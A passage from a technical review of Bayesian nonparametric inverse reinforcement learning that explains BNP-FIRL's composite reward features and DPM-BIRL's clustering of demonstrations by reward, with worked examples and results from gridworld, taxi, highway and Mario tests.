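This prior allows any reward function of the atomic features. A conjunction that mentions every atomic feature picks out one combination of their values, so a weighted sum of such conjunctions can give each combination its own reward. The prior makes long lists of conjunctions improbable, so inferring a complicated reward takes more evidence.

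### Sampling the formulas

No formula gives this posterior directly, so Choi and Kim use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). They start from some setting of x, Z, U and w and change one part at a time, in such a way that the chain visits each setting in proportion to its posterior probability. One sweep makes five kinds of move:

1. **Include or exclude an atomic feature.** The odds of setting its entry in x to 1 are the ratio of the two likelihoods times the prior odds, which rise with the number of other atomic features in use.
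2. **Negate a condition.** Both values of an entry in U have the same prior probability, so only the likelihood matters.
3. **Add a condition to an existing composite feature, or remove one.** If m other atomic features belong to the composite feature, the prior odds of joining it are m to M − m.
4. **Create composite features.** The sampler draws a number of new columns from a Poisson distribution with mean α/M. Each starts with a single condition, and its weight comes from the prior. The sampler accepts the proposal with probability equal to the likelihood ratio, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1.
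5. **Change a weight.** The sampler draws a new value from a normal distribution around the old one, and accepts or rejects it according to the likelihood and the prior on weights.

(For the fourth move, the paper's running text divides α by the position of the atomic feature, but the pseudocode uses α/M. The pseudocode is right, because the sampler treats each atomic feature as the last customer to arrive.)

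With 128 atomic features, four of them already in use, and β₁ = β₂ = 1, the prior odds of including another in the first move are about 1 to 25. The new feature must therefore make the demonstrations about 25 times as probable before the sampler is more likely than not to include it. A feature that fits a few actions by chance often won't raise the probability that much.

Computation is the main difficulty. The likelihood depends on the optimal Q-values, and changing the reward of even one state can change the Q-values everywhere. Almost every proposal that alters the reward therefore requires solving the planning problem again, even if the sampler then rejects the proposal. With 128 atomic and four composite features, one sweep considers about 1,150 changes. An implementation can skip planning for changes that leave the reward the same, such as negating a condition that is switched off in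 x. GPIRL also solves a planning problem at every step, but it then uses the gradient to improve all the rewards and kernel settings together.

Because the sampler changes one entry at a time, it also has trouble finding some conjunctions. It usually keeps a new composite feature only if the feature's first condition already helps to explain the behaviour. This works well in objectworld, where most cells near colour 1 are bad and the sampler can add the exception for colour 2 afterwards. The sampler would have more trouble finding a reward that depends on two conditions if neither is informative alone.

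### A learned objectworld reward

Choi and Kim use a version of objectworld in which the reward is 1 in cells less than 3 steps from colour 1 and less than 2 from colour 2, −2 where only the first condition holds, and 0 elsewhere. Two conjunctions are enough to express this. BNP-FIRL found four, writing dᵢ for the distance to the nearest object of colour i:

| Weight | Composite feature |
|---|---|
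| 8.61 | d₁ < 3 and d₂ < 2 |
| −11.53 | d₁ < 3 and not d₂ < 2 |
| −7.29 | d₁ < 3 and not d₂ < 2 and d₃ < 9 |
| 0.51 | not d₃ < 9 |

A cell's reward is the sum of the weights of the features that are true there. A cell near colour 1 but not colour 2, with colour 3 less than 9 steps away, gets −11.53 − 7.29 = −18.82. The next table lists the total for every kind of cell.

| Cell | True reward | Learned reward, d₃ < 9 | Learned reward, d₃ ≥ 9 |
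|---|---|---|---|
| Near colours 1 and 2 | 1 | 8.61 | 9.12 |
| Near colour 1 only | −2 | −18.82 | −11.02 |
| Not near colour 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

The learned numbers are much larger than the true ones, but this scale is arbitrary because doubling all the weights has the same effect on the Boltzmann likelihood as doubling η. Dividing the column for d₃ < 9 by 8.61 gives 1, −2.19 and 0, which is close to the true values.

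Colour 3 is a distractor that should have no effect, yet it appears in two of the four features. When colour 3 is far away, the same division gives 1.06, −1.28 and 0.06. The penalty is then over a third too small, so an agent may walk further through penalised cells than it should. The 0.51 matters less because it makes the agent move away from colour 3 where no rewarded cell is within reach, and the true reward there is 0 on both sides of the boundary.

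FIRL produced 21 features from the same problem. It divides states into groups that don't overlap, so each state has exactly one composite feature, whereas a state in BNP-FIRL can have several. If a reward were the sum of five unrelated yes/no bonuses, BNP-FIRL would need five features and FIRL would need 32 groups, one for each combination.

The list in the table comes from the single most probable sample. Choi and Kim don't average the lists, because their lengths vary between samples. They do average the rewards, and they use this posterior mean to score the method. The reward shown in the table is therefore slightly different from the one used to compute the reported scores.

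### Comparisons with FIRL and GPIRL

Choi and Kim ran all three methods on 32 × 32 objectworlds with 20-step paths. They used 10 random training worlds and tested each learned reward in 10 new ones. When the demonstrations came from the optimal policy, BNP-FIRL had a lower expected value difference than FIRL and about the same as GPIRL. FIRL's assumption of a perfect demonstrator was true in this test, so it doesn't explain FIRL's worse score. Choi and Kim attribute that score mainly to the fact that FIRL's groups cannot overlap.

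Choi and Kim then made the demonstrator choose a random action 20% of the time, and this time BNP-FIRL outperformed both other methods. They suspect that its likelihood is particularly robust to noise. This is possible, although neither the Boltzmann model nor the maximum-entropy model fits a demonstrator who makes serious mistakes as often as harmless ones. The experiment also does not separate this explanation from the effect of averaging. BNP-FIRL averages over many sampled rewards, which can by itself reduce the influence of a few odd actions, while GPIRL returns a single estimate.

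The set-up also suited conjunctions because the atomic features included the exact thresholds in the true reward, "d₁ < 3" and "d₂ < 2". BNP-FIRL only had to select these two from the 128 atomic features and combine them.

On the highway, the demonstrator followed the same police rule as in the GPIRL tests. BNP-FIRL learned from 200 steps of optimal driving, using 31 atomic features. It again did better than FIRL but slightly worse than GPIRL, although BNP-FIRL and GPIRL both learned rewards that looked very similar to the true one. The rule applies to police cars or police motorcycles, but conjunctions have no "or". BNP-FIRL can express the exception as "fast and no police car near and no police motorcycle near", which takes more conditions than a rule about one kind of vehicle.

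### Taxi drivers in San Francisco

Choi and Kim also applied BNP-FIRL to real drivers with unknown goals. They took 500 trips by 10 taxis from GPS traces recorded in San Francisco and matched them to a map of 20,531 road segments. Each segment is a state and each turn is an action. Every trip has its own destination, where the reward is zero, and all other rewards are negative. The trips share the same composite features and weights, so the method learns one set of preferences from 500 planning problems.

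The atomic features described the type of road, its speed limit, the number of lanes, whether it was one-way, and the angle of the turn. Choi and Kim measured how many turns each method predicted correctly on held-out trips, and what share of the distance it placed on the correct roads.

| Method | Correct turns | Correct route distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06% | 32.91% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, linear reward | 80.27% | 42.80% |
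| Weights set from feature counts | 83.79% | 43.42% |
| Bayesian IRL (MAP), linear reward | 84.97% | 46.87% |
| BNP-FIRL, most probable sample | 86.22% | 48.42% |
| BNP-FIRL, posterior mean | 86.28% | 48.70% |

BNP-FIRL did best on both measures, but most of the improvement over the shortest path came from using road preferences at all. The best linear method already gained almost 8 percentage points in turns, and composite features added another 1.3. The 1.8-point lead in route distance is only about one and a half times its standard error, if the errors of the two methods are independent. The single most probable sample did nearly as well as the posterior mean, so using one readable set of formulas loses almost no accuracy here.

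Choi and Kim did not run GPIRL or FIRL on the taxi data, because neither was easy to adapt to many planning problems that share one reward. The test therefore shows a small benefit from combining features, but it does not show whether conjunctions describe real drivers better than a Gaussian process does.

The nine learned features are mostly easy to interpret. The largest penalty, −2.40, is for hard left turns. The next largest, −1.98, is for any turn on a highway except the soft right that leads to an exit. Going straight along a two-way, single-lane primary street with a limit of 20–30 mph has a total reward of −0.85, while a hard left there has a total reward of −3.49. Ignoring discounting, the drivers would go about three such segments further to avoid the turn.

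Highways and roads with speed limits above 40 mph also have penalties, which Choi and Kim explain by the short trips, which averaged 2.27 miles. The lack of an atomic feature for segment length may also matter. A long stretch of highway counts as one step, just like a short block, so the weights on road types may partly reflect how the map divides the roads.

### What readable features buy and what they cost

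A readable reward allows a person to notice errors without knowing the true reward. For example, anyone who knows that colour 3 is irrelevant can see the problem in the objectworld list. GPIRL's relevance weights can also show that a distractor affects the reward, but not in which combinations or in which direction. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) learn rewards from human preferences and similarly argue that people find it hard to assess the robustness and alignment of a reward they cannot interpret.

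Correcting the feature list by hand can distort the reward. Deleting the two features that mention colour 3 from the objectworld reward leaves weights of 8.61 and −11.53, or 1 and −1.34 after rescaling. The true penalty is −2, but the learned reward had split it between two features, and the deletion removes part of it. A designer should therefore remove colour 3, the distractor, from the atomic features and refit the weights.

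Some of the taxi formulas also contain redundant conditions. The feature for turns on a highway specifies that the road is not a secondary street, which is already true of every highway. The condition does not change the reward, so the formula fits the demonstrations equally well with or without it, and only the prior favors leaving it out.

The greater drawback is that a designer must supply every atomic feature that might matter. This includes choosing the thresholds, although Choi and Kim call the assumption small. If the list had only "d₁ < 2" and "d₁ < 4", no conjunction could express a boundary at 3. A full set of thresholds avoids this problem but makes the list long, with 384 atomic features for 12 colours on a 32 × 32 grid. A reward that falls steadily over ten steps also needs about ten thresholds, while a Gaussian process can represent it with a single smooth curve.

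Conjunctions suit rules with exceptions better than rules about quantities. In binary world, the reward depends on the number of blue cells among nine, and a conjunction that leaves out one cell can match both a pattern with four blue cells and a pattern with five. Using conjunctions that specify all nine cells would take 252 composite features, one for each pattern with a nonzero reward.

Later work has sought readable rewards in other ways. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) presents a method for continuous control that automatically selects relevant state features and builds a compact reward from them.

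### Latent features without a reward

The IBP can also create features from raw observations, so nobody has to supply them. Hahn and Zoubir (2017), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making*, treat each observation as a weighted sum of hidden patterns. The IBP determines how many patterns there are and which parts of the observation each one covers. Each pattern has its own action probabilities, and the model averages them, weighted by how strongly each pattern is present. The model has no reward function or transition probabilities, so fitting it requires no planning.

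Hahn and Zoubir tested it on laser scans of a car's surroundings in city traffic. In a traffic jam, the model found 31 patterns and predicted 74.32% of the held-out actions, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common action. In a scene with a lane change, it found 17 patterns and predicted 73.33%. Some patterns had a clear meaning, such as a slower vehicle ahead, which led to braking. But the recordings had ten frames a second, and the test set was a random fifth of those frames, so most test frames had a nearly identical neighbour in the training data.

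The scans had so many values that they outweighed the driver's actions when the model was fitted, so Hahn and Zoubir had to give the actions more weight to get good predictions. Because the patterns show what the driver was reacting to rather than what the driver wanted, an agent can use them to copy the driver's reactions in similar traffic, but not to plan for new conditions.

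## Inferring an unknown number of experts: the DPM-BIRL algorithm

In their taxi study, Choi and Kim assumed that the drivers of all ten taxis had the same preferences. Most IRL methods assume that all the demonstrations they are given reflect the same preferences, but this is often false in practice. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (Arora, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) describes workers on a processing line who sort onions and use two techniques to find blemishes. The workers either pick up a few onions and inspect them closely, or roll the onions over where they lie, which covers more onions but less accurately. Recordings of such a line are not labeled with the technique used, and an observer may not know how many techniques there are.

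Choi and Kim's 2012 paper, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, introduced DPM-BIRL a year before BNP-FIRL. The algorithm adds a Dirichlet process mixture (DPM) to Bayesian IRL (BIRL). It sorts unlabelled demonstrations into clusters, learns a reward for each cluster, and infers the number of clusters from the data.

### Between one reward and one per demonstration

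Suppose two people use the three-cell corridor. Person A has rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 at L, M and R, and person B has 0, 0.6 and 1. With γ = 0.9, A walks to L and stays there, while B walks to R and stays there. Their average rewards are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, so the best policy from M under the average is to stay at M, where neither person would stop. By their own rewards, each person would earn 6 by staying at M instead of 9.6 by walking to their preferred end.

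No single reward can explain both people's demonstrations well, even if the algorithm that fits it returns something other than the average. From M, A moves left and B moves right. Under any one reward, the probabilities of these two moves add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is one half or less.

Fitting a separate reward to each demonstration avoids this mixing but leaves very little data for each reward. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, give the example of urban planning, where one traveller's routes over a week may be too few to learn from.

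DPM-BIRL groups two demonstrations together if one reward could have produced both. A researcher could instead fit a reward to each demonstration separately and then group the similar ones, but Choi and Kim object that each fit may be unreliable and that there may be too few fits to form meaningful groups. Comparing reward values is also a poor way to tell whether two demonstrations share an aim. The walk from L to R was optimal under rewards of 0, 0, 1 and also under 1, 0, 2, so two separate fits to the same walk could end up far apart. Mone (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls DPM-BIRL's approach "reward-first" and observes that most methods for several aims follow it.

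### Earlier methods for several aims

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, had already clustered demonstrations by reward, but the user must choose the number of clusters K. Their method uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which starts from random rewards and repeats two steps:

1. Compute the probability that demonstration i belongs to cluster j. It is proportional to the cluster's current share of the data times the probability of the demonstration under the cluster's reward.
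2. Refit the reward of each cluster by maximum likelihood, with every demonstration weighted by its probability of belonging there, and update the shares.

In one test, two experts produced 12 paths across a 5 × 5 grid with puddles. One expert avoided the puddles and the other ignored them. With five clusters (K = 5), EM found two distinct policies and three copies, and it divided ambiguous paths between clusters. The extra clusters did little harm here, although someone had to recognize the copies. With too few clusters, the method has to merge experts who have different aims.

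For a new demonstration, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues average the cluster rewards, weighted by the probability that the demonstration belongs to each cluster, and plan for the result. If A and B are equally likely in the corridor, this agent stays at M, which is a reasonable hedge because it earns 6 in either case, while walking to L earns 9.6 or 0.6, an average of 5.1. Averaging therefore helps when the agent doesn't know whose aim to serve, but is harmful when the data could have resolved that uncertainty. On a simulated highway with four driving styles, using the clusters led to better driving than pooling all the data or learning from the new demonstration alone.

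Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, give each demonstration its own reward but assume that all the rewards come from one unknown distribution. The method learns this shared prior from all the demonstrations, so each demonstration also informs the reward estimates for the others. In tests on random environments with one 50-step demonstration per task, the shared prior helped more as the number of tasks grew, while a model with a single common reward slowly got worse.

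Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also use a Dirichlet distribution, but as a prior on how a total reward of 1 is divided among the states. Their method does not group demonstrations, even those with similar rewards, so it does not estimate how many different aims there are.

### The model

DPM-BIRL assumes that M demonstrations arise as follows:

1. The Chinese restaurant process, with concentration parameter α, assigns each demonstration to a cluster.
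2. Each cluster k receives a vector of reward weights rₖ. Every weight comes independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
3. The demonstrator chooses actions with the Boltzmann probabilities for the reward of that cluster.

Let c stand for the list of cluster assignments and Xₘ for demonstration m. With K clusters in use, the posterior is

P(c, r₁, …, r_K | D) ∝ P(c|α) × Π P(rₖ) × Π P(Xₘ | reward of its cluster)

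where the first product covers the clusters and the second covers the demonstrations. The second product always favours splitting, since a reward that serves fewer demonstrations can fit them more closely. P(c|α) usually works against it. With α = 1 and six demonstrations, a single cluster has a prior probability of 1/6, and one particular split into two groups of three has 1/180. The prior on weights adds a further cost, because most values of a new reward would fit badly.

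Choi and Kim assume that the reward stays the same throughout a demonstration, so the model cannot represent a person whose goal changes halfway through. The model also treats the confidence parameter η as known. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2014) later found that accuracy in single-reward problems is sensitive to such fixed values, and they put a prior on η instead.

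### Moving a demonstration between clusters

The sampler alternates between updating the assignments and updating the rewards. For each demonstration, an assignment update has three steps:

1. Set the demonstration aside and propose a cluster for it using the restaurant process, as if it were the last customer to arrive.
2. If the proposal is a new cluster, draw its reward from the prior.
3. Accept the proposal with probability min(1, P(Xₘ | proposed reward) / P(Xₘ | current reward)).

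Cluster sizes and α affect only the first step. Neal (2000) shows in *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models* that when the proposal comes from the prior, the prior terms cancel in the acceptance probability, leaving only the likelihoods. A more direct sampler would weight a new cluster by the likelihood averaged over the whole prior, an average that has no closed form in IRL.

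Suppose there are six demonstrations and α = 1. Demonstration 6 is in cluster 1 with three others, and the other two are in cluster 2. The table shows one update with invented likelihoods, including one for a new reward that the sampler drew from the prior.

| Proposal | Chance of proposal | Likelihood of demonstration 6 | Chance of acceptance | Chance of this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 (current) | 3/6 | 0.002 | no change | 0.50 |
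| Cluster 2 | 2/6 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.33 |
| New cluster | 1/6 | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

In the remaining 12.5% of cases, the sampler proposes the new cluster, rejects it and leaves the demonstration where it was.

After a move to cluster 2, the sampler proposes a return to cluster 1 with probability 3/6 and accepts it with probability 0.002/0.010 = 0.2, so the demonstration returns with probability 0.1. If the two rewards stay fixed, the demonstration spends 0.333/0.1 = 3.3 times as long in cluster 2 as in cluster 1. This equals the posterior ratio, because cluster 2 has two-thirds as many other members but gives the demonstration a likelihood five times as high.

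Moves between existing clusters are cheap, because the Q-values for their rewards are already available. A new cluster requires solving another planning problem.

### Why blind draws rarely start a cluster

The algorithm draws a new reward from the prior without using the demonstration it has to explain. It then compares this reward with that of the current cluster, which earlier updates have usually fitted to several demonstrations. The more weights the reward function has, the less likely a random draw is to replace the current one.

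Suppose, as a simplification, that a reward explains a demonstration well only if every weight has the right sign. A random draw from a prior centred on zero meets this condition once in 64 attempts with 6 weights, and once in 65,536 with 16. Real behaviour often depends on only a few of the weights, so the true odds are better, but each additional relevant weight lowers them in the same way. The sampler also rarely proposes new clusters, doing so only once in 30 updates with α = 1 and 30 demonstrations.

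Neal describes the general problem that a single high-dimensional observation often narrows down the parameters far more than the prior does, so a moderate number of draws from the prior may include none that fit it. A sampler that cannot find a suitable reward may leave two people in one cluster for a long time, even if the posterior strongly favours separating them.

According to Neal, the method that Choi and Kim use appears to perform adequately in practice, but other samplers may start clusters more efficiently. One of Neal's alternatives proposes a new cluster whenever the demonstration currently shares one, and corrects the acceptance probability accordingly. Another compares several new draws with all the existing clusters at once. Both still draw new rewards from the prior, and in IRL each extra draw requires solving another planning problem.

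### Following the gradient within each cluster

After the assignments, DPM-BIRL updates the reward of each cluster. Let f(r) be the probability of the cluster's demonstrations under reward r times the prior probability of r. The sampler proposes

r* = r + ½τ² ∇log f(r) + τε

where τ sets the step size and ε is a vector of standard normal noise. This is a Langevin update. The gradient pushes the reward towards a better fit, and the noise makes the chain explore the posterior instead of settling on one peak. With τ = 0.1, for example, a slope of 10 raises a weight by 0.05 on average, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

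The derivative of Q⋆(s, a) with respect to one weight is the discounted total of that weight's feature expected if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. In the gradient of the log likelihood, each demonstrated action contributes η times the difference between this total and its average over the available actions, weighted by their Boltzmann probabilities. Following the gradient therefore raises a weight if the demonstrators chose actions that lead to more of its feature than the current reward predicts.

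The sampler accepts the proposal with probability

min(1, f(r*) g(r*, r) / (f(r) g(r, r*)))

where g(x, y) is the probability density of proposing y from x. This factor is necessary because the gradient makes some steps more likely than the steps back. (The published formula for g uses x − y where it should use y − x, so an implementation that copies it would accept the wrong proportion of steps.)

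Computing each gradient requires finding an optimal policy and inverting a matrix. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this computation by storing derivatives and reusing them when a new reward has the same optimal policy as one they have already tried. An update in DPM-BIRL still takes much less computation than an iteration of EM, which runs a complete IRL algorithm for every cluster.

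### A shortcut for new demonstrations

Once the sampler has run, it can handle a new demonstration without being rerun from scratch. Under the Chinese restaurant process, the demonstration may join an existing cluster k with nₖ members or start a new one with a reward drawn from the prior. Unlike the EM method, DPM-BIRL therefore allows for a person whose goal is not among those already found.

The new reward again involves an average over the whole prior. Choi and Kim replace the prior with a single point r̂, the MAP estimate from the new demonstration X alone. For one sample of the clusters, the estimated reward is then

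r = (1/Z) × (α P(X|r̂) r̂ + Σ nₖ P(X|rₖ) rₖ)

where Z makes the weights sum to 1. The full method averages the sum over all the samples from the posterior.

Suppose that α = 1 and that six earlier demonstrations form clusters of four and two. The new demonstration has a likelihood of 0.001 under the first cluster's reward, 0.008 under the second's and 0.010 under r̂. The weights are proportional to 4 × 0.001, 2 × 0.008 and 1 × 0.010, which gives 13%, 53% and 33%.

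The shortcut probably gives too much weight to a new aim. It uses the likelihood of r̂, a reward chosen to fit this demonstration, whereas the exact calculation would use the average likelihood under the prior. If only one draw in 64 from the prior fits as well as r̂ and the others hardly fit at all, the new aim's weight in the example falls from 33% to less than 1%. The result is also an average of rewards, so when the weights are evenly divided it may be a compromise that suits none of the candidates.

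### Gridworld and highway tests

Choi and Kim compared DPM-BIRL with the EM method and with Bayesian IRL run separately on each demonstration. The first test used 8 × 8 gridworlds divided into 16 square regions, with one reward weight per region. Each problem had three reward functions. Each weight was nonzero with probability 0.2, so a typical reward function involved only about three regions. The demonstrations were 40 steps long, and Choi and Kim averaged the results over ten random problems.

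With few demonstrations per reward, neither clustering method grouped them well, and both scored about the same as separate fits. With more demonstrations, both did better than separate fits, and DPM-BIRL did significantly better than EM, even when EM had the correct number of clusters. DPM-BIRL's advantage therefore does not come only from inferring that number. EM can get stuck in a poor grouping near its random starting point, while a sampler can leave one because it sometimes accepts a worse fit. DPM-BIRL also converged much faster.

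The second test used a three-lane highway with six yes/no features, covering collisions, the agent's lane and its speed. Two drivers drove fast and avoided collisions, one in the left lane and the other in the right. The third drove slowly and liked to hit other cars. Each supplied three demonstrations of 40 steps. The table gives averages over ten data sets, with standard errors for the expected value difference (EVD). The last column gives the EVD for new demonstrations by one of the same drivers.

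| Method | EVD | Clusters found | EVD, new demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fits | 0.52 ± 0.05 | – | 0.41 |
| EM, at most 3 clusters | 4.53 ± 0.96 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| EM, at most 6 clusters | 0.89 ± 0.57 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| DPM-BIRL, uniform prior | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| DPM-BIRL, normal prior | 0.36 ± 0.05 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

EM did worst when the maximum number of clusters was set to the true number of drivers. It found 2.2 clusters on average in that setting, so it often merged drivers with different aims. Allowing more clusters helped it recover from a bad initialization, but it still did worse on average than no grouping. A single reward shared by a driver who avoids collisions and one who seeks them can be much worse than an uncertain reward learned from 40 steps.

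DPM-BIRL's average lead of 0.54 over EM with six clusters is uncertain because it is slightly smaller than EM's standard error of 0.57. That large standard error probably reflects a few very bad runs among many good ones. DPM-BIRL's lead over separate fits is smaller, at 0.17, but about two and a half times its standard error.

An average of 3.1 clusters with a standard error of 0.10 is possible only if DPM-BIRL found three clusters in nine of the ten data sets and four in the other. With the uniform prior, it found three clusters in seven data sets and four in the other three. These are good results from nine demonstrations, although the drivers were deliberately very different.

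### Four Mario players

The third test used an open-source simulator of the game *Mario Bros*, with eight yes/no features such as collecting a coin or killing an enemy. Four players each supplied three runs: an expert who collected coins and killed enemies, a coin collector who avoided killing, an enemy killer who avoided coins, and a "speedy Gonzales" who avoided both. The game has too many states for ordinary planning and supplies no transition probabilities, so Choi and Kim learned the rewards with relative entropy IRL, which needs only a simulator. The test therefore provides evidence for the clustering but much less for the Langevin sampler.

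The table shows the five clusters that DPM-BIRL found, with the learned weights for killing an enemy and collecting a coin. The last two columns show how many enemies an agent with each reward killed and how many coins it collected, averaged over 20 random levels.

| Cluster | Runs | Enemy weight | Coin weight | Enemies | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 by the expert, 1 by the coin collector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.10 | 21.60 |
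| 2 | 2 by the coin collector | −0.81 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 21.55 |
| 3 | 2 by the enemy killer | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.80 | 7.55 |
| 4 | 1 by the enemy killer | 1.00 | −0.42 | 1.90 | 7.85 |
| 5 | 3 by speedy Gonzales | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.55 | 6.75 |

Choi and Kim count one mistake, the coin collector's run placed in the expert's cluster. But the enemy killer's third run is alone in cluster 4, so DPM-BIRL found five aims among four players. The rewards of clusters 3 and 4 have the same signs and differ mainly in how strongly they discourage collecting coins. The extra cluster would do little harm to an agent that imitates the enemy killer, but it would mislead a researcher who wanted to count the players.

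EM did worse, even after 100 restarts. With a limit of four clusters, it found only three, one of which combined the expert's runs with two of the coin collector's and one of the enemy killer's. With a limit of eight, it again found three and grouped two of the enemy killer's runs with those of speedy Gonzales.

KAIST AIPR Lab's project page, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, offers a MATLAB implementation and a video of the Mario demonstration, a program that displays the probability that a player belongs to each cluster or to a new one.

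### More rewards, but not more complex ones

In all three tests, the reward was a weighted sum of designer-supplied features. More data can increase the number of rewards in DPM-BIRL, but each reward keeps the same form. The algorithm can separate a fast driver from a slow one, but it cannot express a driver's wish to slow down only near the police unless "fast and police near" is already a feature. It might instead assign that driver's demonstrations to two clusters, one for roads with police and one for roads without. Rajasekaran and colleagues suggest that separate clusters may indicate such a missing feature, which is one reason not to treat the number of clusters as the number of people.

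If every state and action had its own feature, the reward would no longer be restricted to a weighted sum of a few properties. But the rewards would not carry over to a new environment, and the sampler would have to draw hundreds of weights at once whenever it proposed a new cluster.

Planning also limits how large a problem can be. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that most methods that handle several aims still work only with discrete states and do not extend to large continuous state spaces. Its example is an EM method that used 17 discrete features to group students by learning behaviour.

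## Later mixture models, and whether the cluster count can be trusted

After DPM-BIRL, several groups kept the open-ended mixture of rewards but changed the fitting method or the form of the rewards. They usually say that their method infers the number of experts from the demonstrations. Statisticians have since shown that the number of clusters inferred with a Dirichlet process mixture can be wrong however much data there is.

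### Behaviour clustering by stochastic EM

Rajasekaran and colleagues combine the Chinese restaurant process with maximum-entropy IRL and fit the model with a stochastic version of EM. For each demonstration, the algorithm computes the probability that it belongs to each existing cluster or to a new one, whose reward is drawn from the prior. It then resamples from these probabilities, which eliminates most of the unlikely clusters. It updates each reward with a single gradient step instead of solving a full IRL problem for every cluster.

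On an 8 × 8 gridworld with three reward functions, the algorithm needed 7 iterations on average to find the correct number of clusters, compared with 13 for DPM-BIRL. This is a weak test of whether it can infer the number of clusters, because there was only one demonstration per reward, so a method that gave every demonstration its own cluster would also have found three.

A more demanding driving test used 25 demonstrations by an aggressive driver and 25 by an evasive one. The algorithm settled on two clusters in fewer than 20 iterations. This correct count did not come from the prior, because under the Chinese restaurant process with the test's α = 3, the expected number of clusters among 50 demonstrations is about nine. A version with the number of clusters fixed at two often put all the demonstrations in one cluster.

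In a robot simulator, again with 25 demonstrations of each style, the algorithm found five clusters, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 members. Rajasekaran and colleagues attribute the three small clusters to inconsistent demonstrations from the program that drove the cars, and consider separating these demonstrations an advantage of the algorithm. They may be right, but Dirichlet process mixtures also tend to produce small extra clusters from clean data.

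The algorithm took 0.81 seconds per iteration in the simulator, compared with 0.13 for single-reward maximum-entropy IRL. It also returns only one estimate of each reward, which may be a local optimum.

### A single optimisation problem

Arora and colleagues replace the sampler with one optimisation problem. Within each cluster, their method looks for the highest-entropy distribution over paths that matches the average features of the cluster's demonstrations. The objective also subtracts the entropy of the cluster shares, which favours a small number of clusters. That entropy is 0 for one cluster, 0.69 for two equal clusters and 1.61 for five equal clusters.

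Arora and colleagues also argue that the Boltzmann likelihood in DPM-BIRL suffers from label bias, which makes a path's probability depend on how many choices the agent faces along the way. Suppose going left leads straight to an exit, going right leads to a choice between two other exits, and all three paths have the same total reward. The Boltzmann model gives the left path a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. The maximum-entropy model gives each path 1/3.

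They tested the method on simulated onion sorting, with one robot arm as the expert and another as the learner. The method had a lower error than DPM-BIRL and the EM method at every number of demonstrations. When the expert inspected onions closely, it put 4 of 12 blemished onions in the bin, while the learner put in 3 with the new method and 2 with DPM-BIRL. With the faster rolling technique, the expert put in 8, and the learner put in 6 with the new method and 5 with DPM-BIRL.

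The learner sometimes got stuck picking up and putting down the same onion, because the method had learned a poor weight for the feature meant to prevent this. The method found two clusters in most runs, but in a few it found only one. It has no posterior over the number of clusters, so a user who saw one cluster would have no warning that two were almost as plausible.

### Neural rewards in a growing mixture

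All of these methods use linear rewards. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a neural network with a shared base and a separate output for each intention, the paper's term for a reward function. The base computes learned features from a state's raw features, and each output is a linear function of the learned features. When the restaurant process opens a new cluster, the network adds an output but keeps the base, so demonstrations from all the experts help train the features.

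The model can be fit in two ways. The first computes the probability that a demonstration belongs to each cluster, then samples its cluster from those probabilities. The second proposes a cluster from the Chinese restaurant process and accepts or rejects it, as DPM-BIRL does. The second takes less time per iteration, but the first converges faster overall.

Both versions had a lower expected value difference than DPM-BIRL and the EM method in three kinds of environment, including in transfer tests. The gap was largest in the multiple-expert versions of objectworld and binary world, where linear rewards were bound to fail. Both versions also did better in the gridworld, which is a fairer test of the mixture itself because the true rewards there were linear.

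The method needs known transition probabilities and must solve a planning problem for every intention, including candidate new ones. With three true rewards and 48 demonstrations, it found more intentions as α increased and performed best for α between 0.5 and 1. Under the restaurant process, the expected number of clusters for 48 demonstrations is 2.9 at α = 0.5 and 4.5 at α = 1. The best settings were therefore those where the expected number under the prior was already roughly right, and a user with unlabelled data would not know the right number.

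### A new implementation of the 2012 model

Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, return to linear rewards and a sampler close to DPM-BIRL. Each sweep has two parts:

1. For each demonstration, draw a new reward from the prior. Then choose an existing cluster with probability proportional to its size times the likelihood of the demonstration under its reward, or a new cluster with probability proportional to α times the likelihood under the new reward.
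2. For each cluster, add a small random step to the reward weights, and accept or reject the result according to the prior and the likelihood of the cluster's demonstrations.

The first part compares all the clusters at once, while DPM-BIRL proposes one at a time. The second part is simpler than DPM-BIRL's Langevin update because it does not use the gradient.

Every likelihood requires Q-values, which the program computes by soft value iteration, updating the soft values of all states 100 times. With a discount factor of 0.95, this reduces the influence of the starting values to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, which is small enough for most purposes.

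The tests used a 10 × 10 objectworld with 16 yes/no features and demonstrations of 20 steps. In the first test, ten demonstrations came from an expert who sought red objects and avoided blue ones, and ten from an expert who did the opposite. With α = 5, the sampler settled on two clusters after about 250 sweeps, and after 500 it had assigned every demonstration correctly.

### The adjusted Rand index

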